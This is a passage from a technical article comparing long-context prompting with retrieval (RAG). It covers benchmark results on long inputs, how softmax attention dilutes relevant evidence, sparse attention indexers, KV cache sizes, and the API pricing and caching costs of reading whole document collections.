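| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 50% | 63% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every indirect question with the short text, so it could identify Brandade. It also answered every direct question with the long text, so it could find the needle there. It failed only when the text was long and the question was indirect. Each figure comes from 16 trials, so a difference such as Gemini 3 Flash's 69% and 81% could easily be chance, but a fall from 100% to 38% is very unlikely to be.

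Brandade is also the question for which embedding search needed so many chunks. Some models have trouble with the same indirect questions as embedding search, so switching from RAG to long-context prompting won't help with those questions. GPT-5 had far less trouble with them.

### Length alone

A long input could lower accuracy even if the model finds the evidence and nothing distracts it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using short problems that models normally solve. They put the necessary information at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

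With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24 points lower than without filler. In a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, about 7,000 tokens of filler cut its accuracy from 96% to 37% but its success at reciting by only 8 points.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces to remove possible distractions, but Llama's accuracy on the addition task still fell by 48 points at 30,000 tokens. Next they masked the filler so the model could not draw on those tokens at all. The only difference from the short version was then the distance between the information and the question, and accuracy on the same task still fell by 50 points.

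Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B even when the blank spaces came first and the information was right next to the question, so the distance between the information and the question doesn't fully explain the drop.

These are small, old models, and larger models from the same period lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, 3 on programming, 1 on multiple-choice questions and none on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the maths. The experiment shows that length alone can lower scores, but its largest losses are weak evidence of how much a current commercial model would lose.

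It also led to a simple remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant passages and then answers from a new, short input containing only those passages and the question. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 36% to 67% on maths problems with 26,000 tokens of filler. For GPT-4o on one of RULER's question-answering tasks, the gain was 4 points at 32,000 tokens and 2 at 128,000. The remedy doesn't help when the model overlooks the evidence, because the model then can't recite it.

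In practice, length, distractors and indirect wording occur together. Chroma gave models 306 questions about past chats, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates were not there, but they were. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores, but they still did better with the short version.

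### Linking two facts

The analyst's question requires the model to link facts from different places, which a single-needle test doesn't measure. Banerjee and colleagues built a synthetic test of this by placing two linked facts at random points among unrelated one-sentence facts. In one example, the model reads on line 56 that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and on line 67 that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question is which smart wearable a company based in Mumbai launched.

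GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to 1 million characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters, but its context window was too small for 1 million. These results are encouraging for questions like the analyst's, which a single search handles badly. The test is easy, though, because the questions share words with the facts, and Banerjee and colleagues made sure that no other fact resembled those facts.

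They also added a second needle to the NoLiMa-based test, such as a statement that Brandade contains fish. The models had to cite every line they relied on, and the table shows how often they cited each of the two needed lines.

| Model | Line on the character's diet | Line on the food or drink |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
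| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

A missing citation doesn't prove that the model overlooked the line. GPT-4o may have left out the citation because its training data already covered Brandade. A variant of the test rules this out by making the second needle false, for example by stating that falafel contains minced lamb, so that the model can find the expected answer only in the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most of these questions correctly. GLM-5.2's score fell from 79% to 72%, and that of GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, fell from 28% to 8%.

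Incomplete citations are also common on real text. In the earlier test on whole news articles, GPT-5 answered 86% of questions correctly, but it gave both the correct answer and every line of evidence for only 28%. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 82% and 8%. Some of the facts on uncited lines may also appear on lines the model did cite. Even so, someone checking an answer can't assume that the cited lines contain all the evidence it depends on.

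Asking for citations can change the answers too. On the indirect questions at 1 million characters, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 81% to 94%. At 200,000 characters, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 88% to 44%.

### Where current models stand

Several of these tests are now too easy to separate the best models. Most models already had near-perfect scores on the basic needle test in 2024. In September 2025, *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) still included two RULER tasks in a leaderboard meant to leave models room for improvement. A year later, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) called RULER "largely saturated" for frontier models.

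Sandlund also tested GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth, where the model must classify many entries in a long document and then answer questions about the totals.

| Document length (tokens) | RULER | OOLONG-synth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 72% |
| 40,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 160,000 | 93% | 56% |
| 320,000 | 95% | 48% |

Finding a few facts in 320,000 tokens was no harder for GPT-5.4 than finding them in 10,000, but counting across the document became much harder, partly because a longer document contains more entries to classify. Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG questions per length, so each score is uncertain by well over 10 points, but the scores clearly fall as the input gets longer.

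Kimi K3 leads AA-LCR with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The test isn't fully saturated, but differences this small are a weak basis for choosing between models. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but it isn't among the top three on AA-LCR, and neither are GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The firm may not have tested all three on AA-LCR yet, but either way, an overall ranking can't replace a score on long documents.

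On a newer test from Artificial Analysis that uses long medical records, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 96.7% for accuracy, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, scores 98.9%. A stricter score also requires the answer to be complete, and one of the leading models reaches only 61.1% on the harder questions. The best models now rarely contradict a long record, but they still leave things out of their answers. Users are less likely to notice an omission than an error, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

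### Finding the effective context length

Hsieh and colleagues defined a model's effective context length as the longest input at which its average RULER score stays above 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models they tested in 2024 advertised a window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed this threshold at that length. GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens but an effective length of 64,000. LWM, with a window of 1 million tokens, didn't pass the threshold even at 4,000.

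A model's effective length depends on the standard chosen. GPT-4 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens, 87% at 64,000 and 81% at 128,000, so its effective length is 64,000 tokens under the 85.6% standard but would be 32,000 under a 90% standard and 128,000 under an 80% standard. The task matters at least as much. GPT-5.4 meets the 85.6% standard on RULER at 320,000 tokens but never meets it on OOLONG-synth, even at 10,000.

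Developers can measure how much a model overlooks on their own task by keeping the questions and evidence fixed and changing only the surrounding text. They first give the model the evidence alone. Any wrong answers here come from a problem with reasoning or knowledge, not with finding the evidence. They then lengthen the input in steps, for example to 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 tokens.

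The text added to lengthen an input should come from the same collection, so that it contains realistic distractors, and each longer version should include all the text of the shorter one. The added text must not contain another answer to the question. Chroma checked this by searching its filler with each question and reading the top ten results. The evidence should also appear at different positions, because a model that does badly only in the middle would otherwise look better or worse than it is.

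The number of test questions limits how precisely a developer can find the input length at which accuracy drops. With 100 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. With 500 questions, the number Hsieh and colleagues used for each task and length, the margin is about 3 points.

For the analyst, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Input length (tokens) | Questions needing one fact | Questions linking three facts |
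|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 98% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 94% |
| 30,000 | 97% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 87% |
| 300,000 | 92% | 80% |

If the analyst needs 90% of answers to be correct, the effective context length is at least 300,000 tokens for single facts, so all ten reports can go into the input. For linked facts it is somewhere between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, which is enough for one report and perhaps three.

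## Why attention loses the relevant passage as the input grows

In most language models, information passes between tokens only through attention. A fact on page 300 can affect the answer only if attention gives it enough weight, and that gets harder as the input grows.

### How attention works

A model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it compares that token's query q with the key k of every token up to that point, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the values v in proportion to the weights:

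score_j = (q · k_j) / √d

weight_j = e^(score_j) / Σ e^(score_i)

output = Σ weight_j × v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and each sum runs over all the tokens compared. The middle step is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and add up to one. A token that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, side by side, and different heads can pick out different things.

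Softmax gives an irrelevant token a small weight, but never zero. A million small weights can add up to more than one large one.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose one relevant token scores s and each of n irrelevant tokens scores 0. The relevant token's weight is then

e^s / (e^s + n)

The table shows this weight for a passage that closely matches the question (s = 10) and for one that matches less closely (s = 7).

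| Irrelevant tokens | Weight, s = 10 | Weight, s = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Either passage gets most of the attention in a short input, but the weaker match loses it much sooner as the input grows. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models fail on indirect questions first as inputs get longer. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the question shared no content words with the item it asked about. Models answered correctly at least nine times in ten when the item was 1,000 tokens back, but almost never when it was 32,000 tokens back.

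Solving the formula for s gives the score needed to hold the weight at a chosen level w:

s = ln n + ln(w / (1 − w))

To keep an attention weight of 0.69, the relevant token needs a score of 10.0 among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, 12.3 among 100,000 and 14.6 among a million. The required score rises by only 2.3 with each tenfold increase in length, but the attention formula does not automatically raise the token's actual score to match.

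A distractor that also scores 10 takes as much attention weight as 22,000 irrelevant tokens. Adding one to an input with 10,000 irrelevant tokens cuts the relevant token's weight from 0.69 to 0.41.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models had to find a code given in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. When similar sentences about randomly chosen nouns filled the same space, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Much of that fall came from the test's design, because some of those sentences gave the river a different code and the model had no way to tell which was right. When no sentence contradicted the right code, accuracy was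 97% to 100% in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens.

In inputs of that length, the attention weight left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while input length explained 2% to 8%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, that probability barely fell until the weight dropped to about 0.35, then fell quickly. A model's attention to the evidence can therefore weaken somewhat without any visible effect.

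Liu also casts doubt on one of Du and colleagues' experiments, in which masked filler lowered accuracy even though the model could not attend to it. At 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the code task by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and this gap may have lowered accuracy because models don't encounter such gaps in training.

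### A model that names the right document

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model to do the search program's job of finding the right document, then measured its attention when it failed. The model, BlockSearch, has 0.6 billion parameters. It is given a collection of short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a question, and must write the code of the document that answers the question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000.

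For comparison, they trained an embedding model, or dense retriever, from the same base model on the same data. The table shows how often each model put the right document first (Recall@1) for 400 web-search questions from the MS MARCO dataset. The last column is explained below.

| Documents | Tokens (approx.) | BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Right document's share of layer 19 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
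| 500 | 45,000 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 95,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 240,000 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 470,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 950,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.01 |

Some of the decline isn't caused by attention. The full collection contains 24 documents per question chosen because they resemble what the question asks for. The 500-document version contains the 400 correct documents and 100 others drawn at random, so there is on average only one look-alike for every four questions. Larger collections are harder for any method, and the dense retriever's score also falls, but BlockSearch starts level with it and ends near zero.

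The last column helps explain why. BlockSearch determines the first digit of the code at layer 19. Because a layer's attention output is a weighted sum over tokens, Gollapudi and colleagues could separate the right document's contribution from the rest. That contribution's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the total output shrank by only 36%. Text from other documents took its place, so the later layers received a fairly strong signal about the wrong documents.

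With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 attention heads ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model identified it for only 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, the figures were 8% and 0.2%. The model therefore left some of the available information unused, though the comparison overstates how much it could have used, because it has no means of selecting the right head for each question.

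In the six heads that did most of the searching, the right document's weight fell from 0.82 to 0.002 as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. Dilution across more documents explains only part of this fall, since it would have lowered the weight only to about 0.19 if the scores had stayed the same. The rest came from changes in the scores, with the right document's highest score dropping from 25.3 to 13.9.

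BlockSearch's design suggests why. Its documents don't attend to one another, so the right document's keys hardly change when the collection grows. The change must be in the question's query, which layer 19 builds from the output of earlier layers. Those layers had probably already mixed in text from the wrong documents, making the query a worse match for the right one. If so, dilution compounds from layer to layer, and the one-layer formula understates it.

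### Sharper scores and fewer documents

If the necessary score grows with the logarithm of the length, one remedy is to multiply all the scores by that logarithm. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed this, and *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) developed it for long inputs. If the relevant token scores Δ above the others and the model multiplies scores by c × ln n, the weight becomes approximately

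1 / (1 + n^(1 − cΔ))

As the input grows from 10,000 tokens to a million, the attention weight on the relevant token rises from 0.86 to 0.94 if cΔ is 1.2, but falls from 0.14 to 0.06 if cΔ is 0.8. Scaling therefore works only if the relevant token's score is already far enough above the other tokens' scores.

The logarithm isn't always the right factor, because real scores vary. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many competitors score close to the top, which is why earlier analyses arrived at factors from √(log n) to (log n)². *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that attention heads differ too much to share a single factor.

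In BlockSearch, log scaling raised Recall@1 with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The right document's weight was still only 0.019, because scaling also raised the other documents' scores.

The second remedy is to remove most documents from the softmax. Gollapudi and colleagues had the model rank the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and ignore all but the top 256 from layer 17 on. This alone gave 18.8%. Combining it with scaling gave 20.0%, almost the same as the dense retriever's 20.2%. On LIMIT, a dataset of people's likes on which most embedding models do poorly, the combination scored 13.5% with 10,000 documents. This was well above the dense retriever's 2.9%, but far below the 50.1% the same model had scored when the input held only the 46 documents that contain answers.

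Keeping 256 documents is a top-k search inside the model, and it can miss the right document. The 256 included the right document for 96.2% of the MS MARCO questions. For the other 3.8%, the later layers could not recover it.

### How large models select tokens

Several developers have built this kind of selection, generally called sparse attention, into large models, mainly to reduce computation. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists versions of it in six model families: DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax, Qwen, Hunyuan and Kimi.

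In DeepSeek's design, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, a small component called the indexer first gives every earlier position a rough score:

I_j = Σ_h w_h × max(0, q_h · k_j)

The indexer has its own short queries q_h, one for each of its heads h, and its own key k_j for each position. The weights w_h depend on the token that the model is updating. The main attention then applies softmax only to the k highest-scoring positions, and all others get a weight of exactly zero. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) explains how developers can add an indexer to an already trained model. They first train the indexer alone to reproduce full attention's weights, then train both the indexer and the model together.

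The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash merges every four tokens into one entry before selecting which entries to read. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of its layers select 512 entries each, and another 20 read the whole input in a form compressed 128 to 1. For the analyst's ten reports, each of the 21 layers would select 512 of 75,000 entries, or 0.7%. The other 20 layers would read about 2,300 coarse summaries.

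This is retrieval inside the model, and it can fail as RAG does, because a passage that ranks below the cutoff contributes nothing. But it has an important advantage over an ordinary RAG search, because the model makes a new selection for every token it processes, in several layers. Once it has worked out that Corvane owns Brackwell, it can select passages about Corvane, which a single search on the analyst's question cannot do.

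Selection rarely leaves out the evidence when it is a single planted sentence, or "needle". *MISA* (2026) found DeepSeek-V3.2 with its original indexer near-perfect on that test up to 128,000 tokens. In *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026), two indexers lowered a small DeepSeek model's scores by at most 5.5 points on single-needle tasks, but by between 8.5 and 31.5 points when the text held several similar needles or several values to report.

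When an indexer misses the relevant passage, selecting blocks by the model's detailed attention scores would sometimes have missed it too. *SparDA* (2026) examined MiniCPM4.1-8B at 64,000 tokens on three tasks with similar needles. The blocks the indexer selected contained the needle 60% of the time on the first task and 27% on the third, which was the hardest. Selecting blocks by the detailed attention scores would have raised those rates to 71% and 28%.

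An indexer still has to score every position, which is slow at a million tokens, so some systems first discard whole blocks of text based on each block's average key. This can discard tokens the indexer would have selected. In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) found that one such shortcut preserved 83.9% of the indexer's selections in GLM-5.3 at 16,000 tokens, but 41.8% at 256,000. An important token is lost in the average when the rest of its block is irrelevant, much as a single sentence can be lost in the embedding of a long chunk. Grouping similar keys instead of neighbouring ones recovered 17 percentage points more at a million tokens, at nearly the same speed.

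*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a different way to save computation. Only eight of the 38 layers that use sparse attention select which positions to attend to, and the rest reuse those selections. Four of those eight search only a pool of up to 16,384 positions that an earlier layer chose, so they can't recover evidence that the earlier layer left out.

Leaving out part of the input often does no harm. Fu, Chang and colleagues (*Spin*, 2026) skipped 30% to 40% of the blocks that an indexer would normally score, and task quality stayed about the same. Losses tend to be larger when the answer is in one short span. In *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026), the largest loss across 16 tasks was 4.48 points, on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, while retrieval and classification tasks lost almost nothing.

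Ding makes a stronger objection, with a proof. Some tasks require a model to work out from the whole text what to look up, and then look it up. Full attention can do this in two layers. A sparse model with a small, fixed number of layers does barely better than guessing if k is too small, even when its layers together can reach every token. But Ding also proves that sparse attention can solve the task without error if k^(L − 1) exceeds the number of entries to choose from, where L is the number of layers. With k = 512 and a million entries, four layers are enough, and large models have dozens. So the proof doesn't show that current models fail at such tasks, or that training teaches them to succeed. Ding also suggests that sparse attention may explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones, but the main evidence is that the two happened at about the same time.

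### Position encoding and training data

Another proposed cause, besides dilution, is the way many models represent position. They rotate each token's query and key through angles that grow with the token's position. Some rotations are so slow that they complete only part of a turn within the longest training text, so a longer input produces angles that did not occur in training.

In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of unfamiliar positions, using models of 345 million parameters trained on 8,000-token inputs. A full-attention model with standard rotations found a single needle every time at 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000. Slowing the rotations, without retraining, raised its score to 99% at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000. Unfamiliar positions can't explain BlockSearch's collapse, because its position numbers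 restart with each document.

Hu and colleagues also compared two sparse designs that used the same position encoding. Both kept their attention about equally concentrated as the input grew. At 128,000 tokens, one still found the needle every time, while the other found it 9% of the time because its selector no longer ranked the block with the evidence first. Limiting how many tokens the model attends to prevents dilution, but the model can still miss the evidence if the selector chooses the wrong blocks.

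Training data may also contribute. If most long training texts have few links between distant passages, a model gets little practice at using such links. A method called LADM, cited in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), therefore selects long training texts by how strongly their parts depend on one another. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of training data.

### Small models and frontier models

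BlockSearch is a tiny model, and its hardest test had about 40 times as many documents as its training inputs. Commercial models train far more on long inputs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, trained on sequences of up to a million tokens for the last quarter of its training. MSA-4B, which is about seven times the size of BlockSearch and built for long inputs, scored 16.0% on the test with 10,000 MS MARCO documents, compared with 0.2% for BlockSearch.

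Gollapudi and colleagues also gave the MS MARCO test to Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training. Its score fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000, which they interpret as the same failure in a commercial model. But much of the decline may come from the growing number of look-alike documents. The dense retriever compares each document with the question separately, so its attention isn't spread over a long input, yet its scores were close to Gemini's. It scored 52.8% with 2,500 documents and 38.5% with 5,000, while Gemini scored 52.0% and 35.0%. Outsiders can't inspect Gemini's attention to check this explanation.

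The softmax formula applies to any model that uses standard attention, whatever its size, but a better-trained model can give the relevant passage a much higher score. GPT-5 rarely failed on indirect questions like the one about Brandade, even in Banerjee and colleagues' longest texts, whereas the models in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* almost never answered such questions at 32,000 tokens. The small-model experiments explain how a model can fail to use a passage that is in its input, but we can't use them to predict the length at which this happens in a particular commercial model.

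## What it costs to read everything

The cost of a long input is much easier to predict than its effect on accuracy. A provider pays for reading the input, keeping the results in memory, and writing the answer. These costs grow with length in different ways, and providers' discounts for repeated text reduce some of them far more than others.

### Reading the input

A model has to process every input token before it can write the first word of its answer. The number of arithmetic operations is approximately

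reading ≈ 2PN + 2LdN²

P is the number of parameters, N the number of input tokens, L the number of layers, and d the width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The term 2PN counts the operations needed to pass every token through the parameters, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The term 2LdN² counts the operations for attention. Each token attends to N/2 earlier tokens on average, and for each earlier token, every layer uses about 2d operations to compute the score and 2d to add up the values.

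A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023) has 70 billion parameters (P), 80 layers (L) and a width (d) of 8,192. For this model, the two terms are equal when the input length N = P/(Ld), or about 107,000 tokens. Doubling the input roughly doubles the work when the input is well below that length, and nearly quadruples it when the input is well above.

For this model, reading the analyst's ten reports (300,000 tokens) takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and reading 20 retrieved chunks (6,000 tokens) takes 8.9 × 10¹⁴. The reports are 50 times as long as the chunks but need 180 times as much computation. On a large server, assumed to sustain 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the model would start answering after 40 seconds with the reports and 0.2 seconds with the chunks.

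### Storing the KV cache

The model needs the keys and values of all the input tokens again for each token it writes, so the server stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

cache = 2 × L × h × s × b × N

The 2 stands for the key and the value, h is the number of KV heads (the separate sets of keys and values in each layer), s is the size of each key or value, and b is the number of bytes used to store each number in them. With 8 KV heads of size 128 and 2-byte numbers, the example model stores 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take 328 GB.

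Memory limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips, with 80 GB of memory each, have 640 GB in total. The model's parameters take up 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB for caches if we ignore working space.

| Input tokens | Operations to read (× 10¹⁵) | KV cache | Requests that fit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.9 | 2 GB | 254 |
| 107,000 | 30 | 35 GB | 14 |
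| 300,000 | 160 | 98 GB | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,451 | 328 GB | 1 |

### Writing the answer

To write one output token, the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory, and with standard attention they also fetch the request's whole KV cache. Requests that run together share one fetch of the parameters, but each needs its own cache:

bytes fetched per output token ≈ 2P/B + cN

B is the number of requests running together, and c is the cache size per token. With five requests of 300,000 tokens each, the server fetches 28 + 98 = 126 GB for each output token. With 254 requests of 6,000 tokens each, it fetches about 2.5 GB. Generating an answer with the full collection in context therefore takes about 50 times as much memory traffic per output token, even if the model processed the reports hours earlier.

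Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of generating output with three models whose weights can be downloaded. They ran each model on 8 or 16 H100s. Each request had an input of random length, up to the size of the context window, and an output of 1,024 tokens. They prepared the caches in advance, so their results leave out the cost of reading the input. They raised the number of simultaneous requests until output per second peaked, and converted that peak into dollars at $3.85 per chip per hour.

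Raising the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens made an output token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. If memory were the only limit, inputs 16 times as long would have raised the cost 16-fold. The increases were probably smaller because computation runs out before memory when requests are short. Some of these models also use cheaper forms of attention. In Qwen 3 Coder Next, three of every four layers keep a fixed-size summary of the input instead of a growing cache. Its cost still rose the most, possibly because it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, which makes output after a short input very cheap.

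A single user on a private machine sees a smaller effect. On a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from NVIDIA, Belcak and colleagues ran one request at a time and found that the delay between output tokens roughly doubled for several models over the lengths they measured. The formula gives a similar result for the example model. With B = 1, fetching the parameters accounts for most of the traffic, and the total rises only from 142 GB with the chunks to 238 GB with the reports.

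### Smaller caches

Developers have made the KV cache much smaller since 2023. *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a blog post by the company three.dev, traces the reduction through six models.

| Model | Main change | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 64 sets of keys and values per layer | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8 sets per layer | 320 GB |
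| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Compressed keys and values | 68.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 8-bit numbers | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Fewer entries than tokens | 3.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Layers share caches, 4-bit numbers | 890 MB |

The post counts in multiples of 1,024, so it gives 320 GB for Llama 2 where the formula above gives 328.

The 150,000-fold reduction in its title overstates how much the cache shrank. That figure starts from 130.5 TB, nearly all of which was a table of attention scores for every pair of tokens. The FlashAttention method removed the need to hold that table in memory. The cache itself shrank about 2,900-fold from Llama 1 and about 370-fold from the 70-billion-parameter example.

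*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* confirms the 890 MB, giving 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the input. The model also keeps a small, fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. For the analyst's reports, the growing part would take 267 MB instead of 98 GB. The main network's 552 billion parameters would still need far more memory, 276 GB even at half a byte each.

Computation has fallen too. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, so the 2PN part of reading is about a ninth of the example model's. Because each layer attends to only a selection of the input, the computation for one output token rises by a quarter when the input grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. These are counts of operations, weighted by numerical precision, not measured speeds or prices. But they suggest that the increases Belcak and colleagues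 found aren't a permanent feature of long inputs.

### The price of a question

Customers pay per token, whatever the provider's own costs are. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* listed prices of $4 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million cached tokens, which the company's servers had already processed for an earlier request. At those rates, sending all ten reports costs $1.20 a question, or $0.12 if they are cached. Sending twenty retrieved chunks costs $0.024, so long-context prompting costs 50 times as much as RAG without caching and 5 times as much with it.

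The real bill would have been twice as high, because OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. It also charges 1.5 times as much for output. Nine reports, at 270,000 tokens, would cost $1.08, and ten would cost $2.40. A developer just above the threshold could save more by leaving out one irrelevant report than by almost any other change.

Prices have since fallen. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones on GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, the surcharge above 272,000 tokens still applies to Sol and also doubles the cached rate.

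| Model | 20 chunks | All ten reports | All ten, cached | Ratio, uncached | Ratio, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ignoring the surcharge | $0.024 | $1.20 | $0.12 | 50 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.024 | $2.40 | $0.24 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.012 | $1.20 | $0.06 | 100 | 5 |

Including output narrows the cost gap between RAG and reading the full collection. If GPT-6.2 Sol writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, they cost $0.05 after 20 chunks and $0.075 after the full collection. The total is then $0.062 for RAG and $0.135 for the cached collection, a ratio of 2.2. Without caching, the ratio is about 21.

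### When caching saves money

Someone has to pay to fill the cache. On recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for at least 30 minutes. If n questions reuse the same documents in time, their total input cost, as a multiple of the normal price for one reading, is

w + (n − 1) × r

Here w is the price of storing the text and r is the price of reusing it, both relative to normal input. On most recent OpenAI models r is 0.1, so two questions cost 1.35 times as much as one normal reading, and ten cost 2.15 times as much. On GPT-6.2 Sol r is 0.05, so ten questions about the analyst's reports cost $2.04, or about 20 cents each, which is 17 times the price of RAG. With 100 questions the average falls to 7.4 cents, about 6 times the price of RAG. The ratio gets close to the 5 in the table only when a collection is heavily used.

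Long gaps between questions can make caching more expensive than not caching. Each reuse extends the cache's 30-minute lifetime, but an analyst who asks one question an hour may find the cache empty every time. Eight such questions would cost $12.00, compared with $9.60 without caching. OpenAI also offers storage for at least 12 hours at 2.5 times the normal input price. With that option, the eight questions would cost $3.42, compared with about 10 cents using RAG.

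The cache works only if the new input matches the old one exactly from the first token. A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so a change near the beginning, such as a new date or a different question placed before the documents, makes the cache unusable for everything after it. If Aldermoor's report comes first and the company corrects it, the model has to process all 300,000 tokens again. If it comes last, the model can reuse the cached keys and values for the other nine reports, provided that the developer marked the end of the ninth as a point to store.

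That marking is easy to get wrong. By default, recent OpenAI models store the input up to the end of the latest message. If the documents and the question are in one message, the stored text includes the question, and the next question won't match it. The developer then has to mark the end of the documents explicitly. A similar problem occurs when each question needs a different set of documents from a collection, because the input changes every time. RAG's input also changes with each question, but reusing stored text would save much less there because the inputs are short.

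Caching can also shorten the wait for an answer, because the model doesn't have to process the same text again. OpenAI lets developers fill the cache before a user asks anything, though it warns that paying the cached price doesn't guarantee a faster response. Cached tokens still count towards the limit on tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a limit of 1 million for the Build tier, which is enough for three questions a minute with all ten reports or 166 with 20 chunks.

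Caching can greatly change how the cost of giving a model whole documents compares with the cost of letting it search them. Belcak and colleagues tested both approaches with GPT-5.6 Sol. On LOONG, a set of 1,600 questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers, none of the whole-document input was cached, and searching cut the bill at list prices from $1,090 to $253. On LongBench v2, another set of long-document questions, 84% of the whole-document input was cached, and searching raised the bill from $79 to $90. On the same LongBench v2 questions, searching cut Claude Opus 4.5's bill by about a third.

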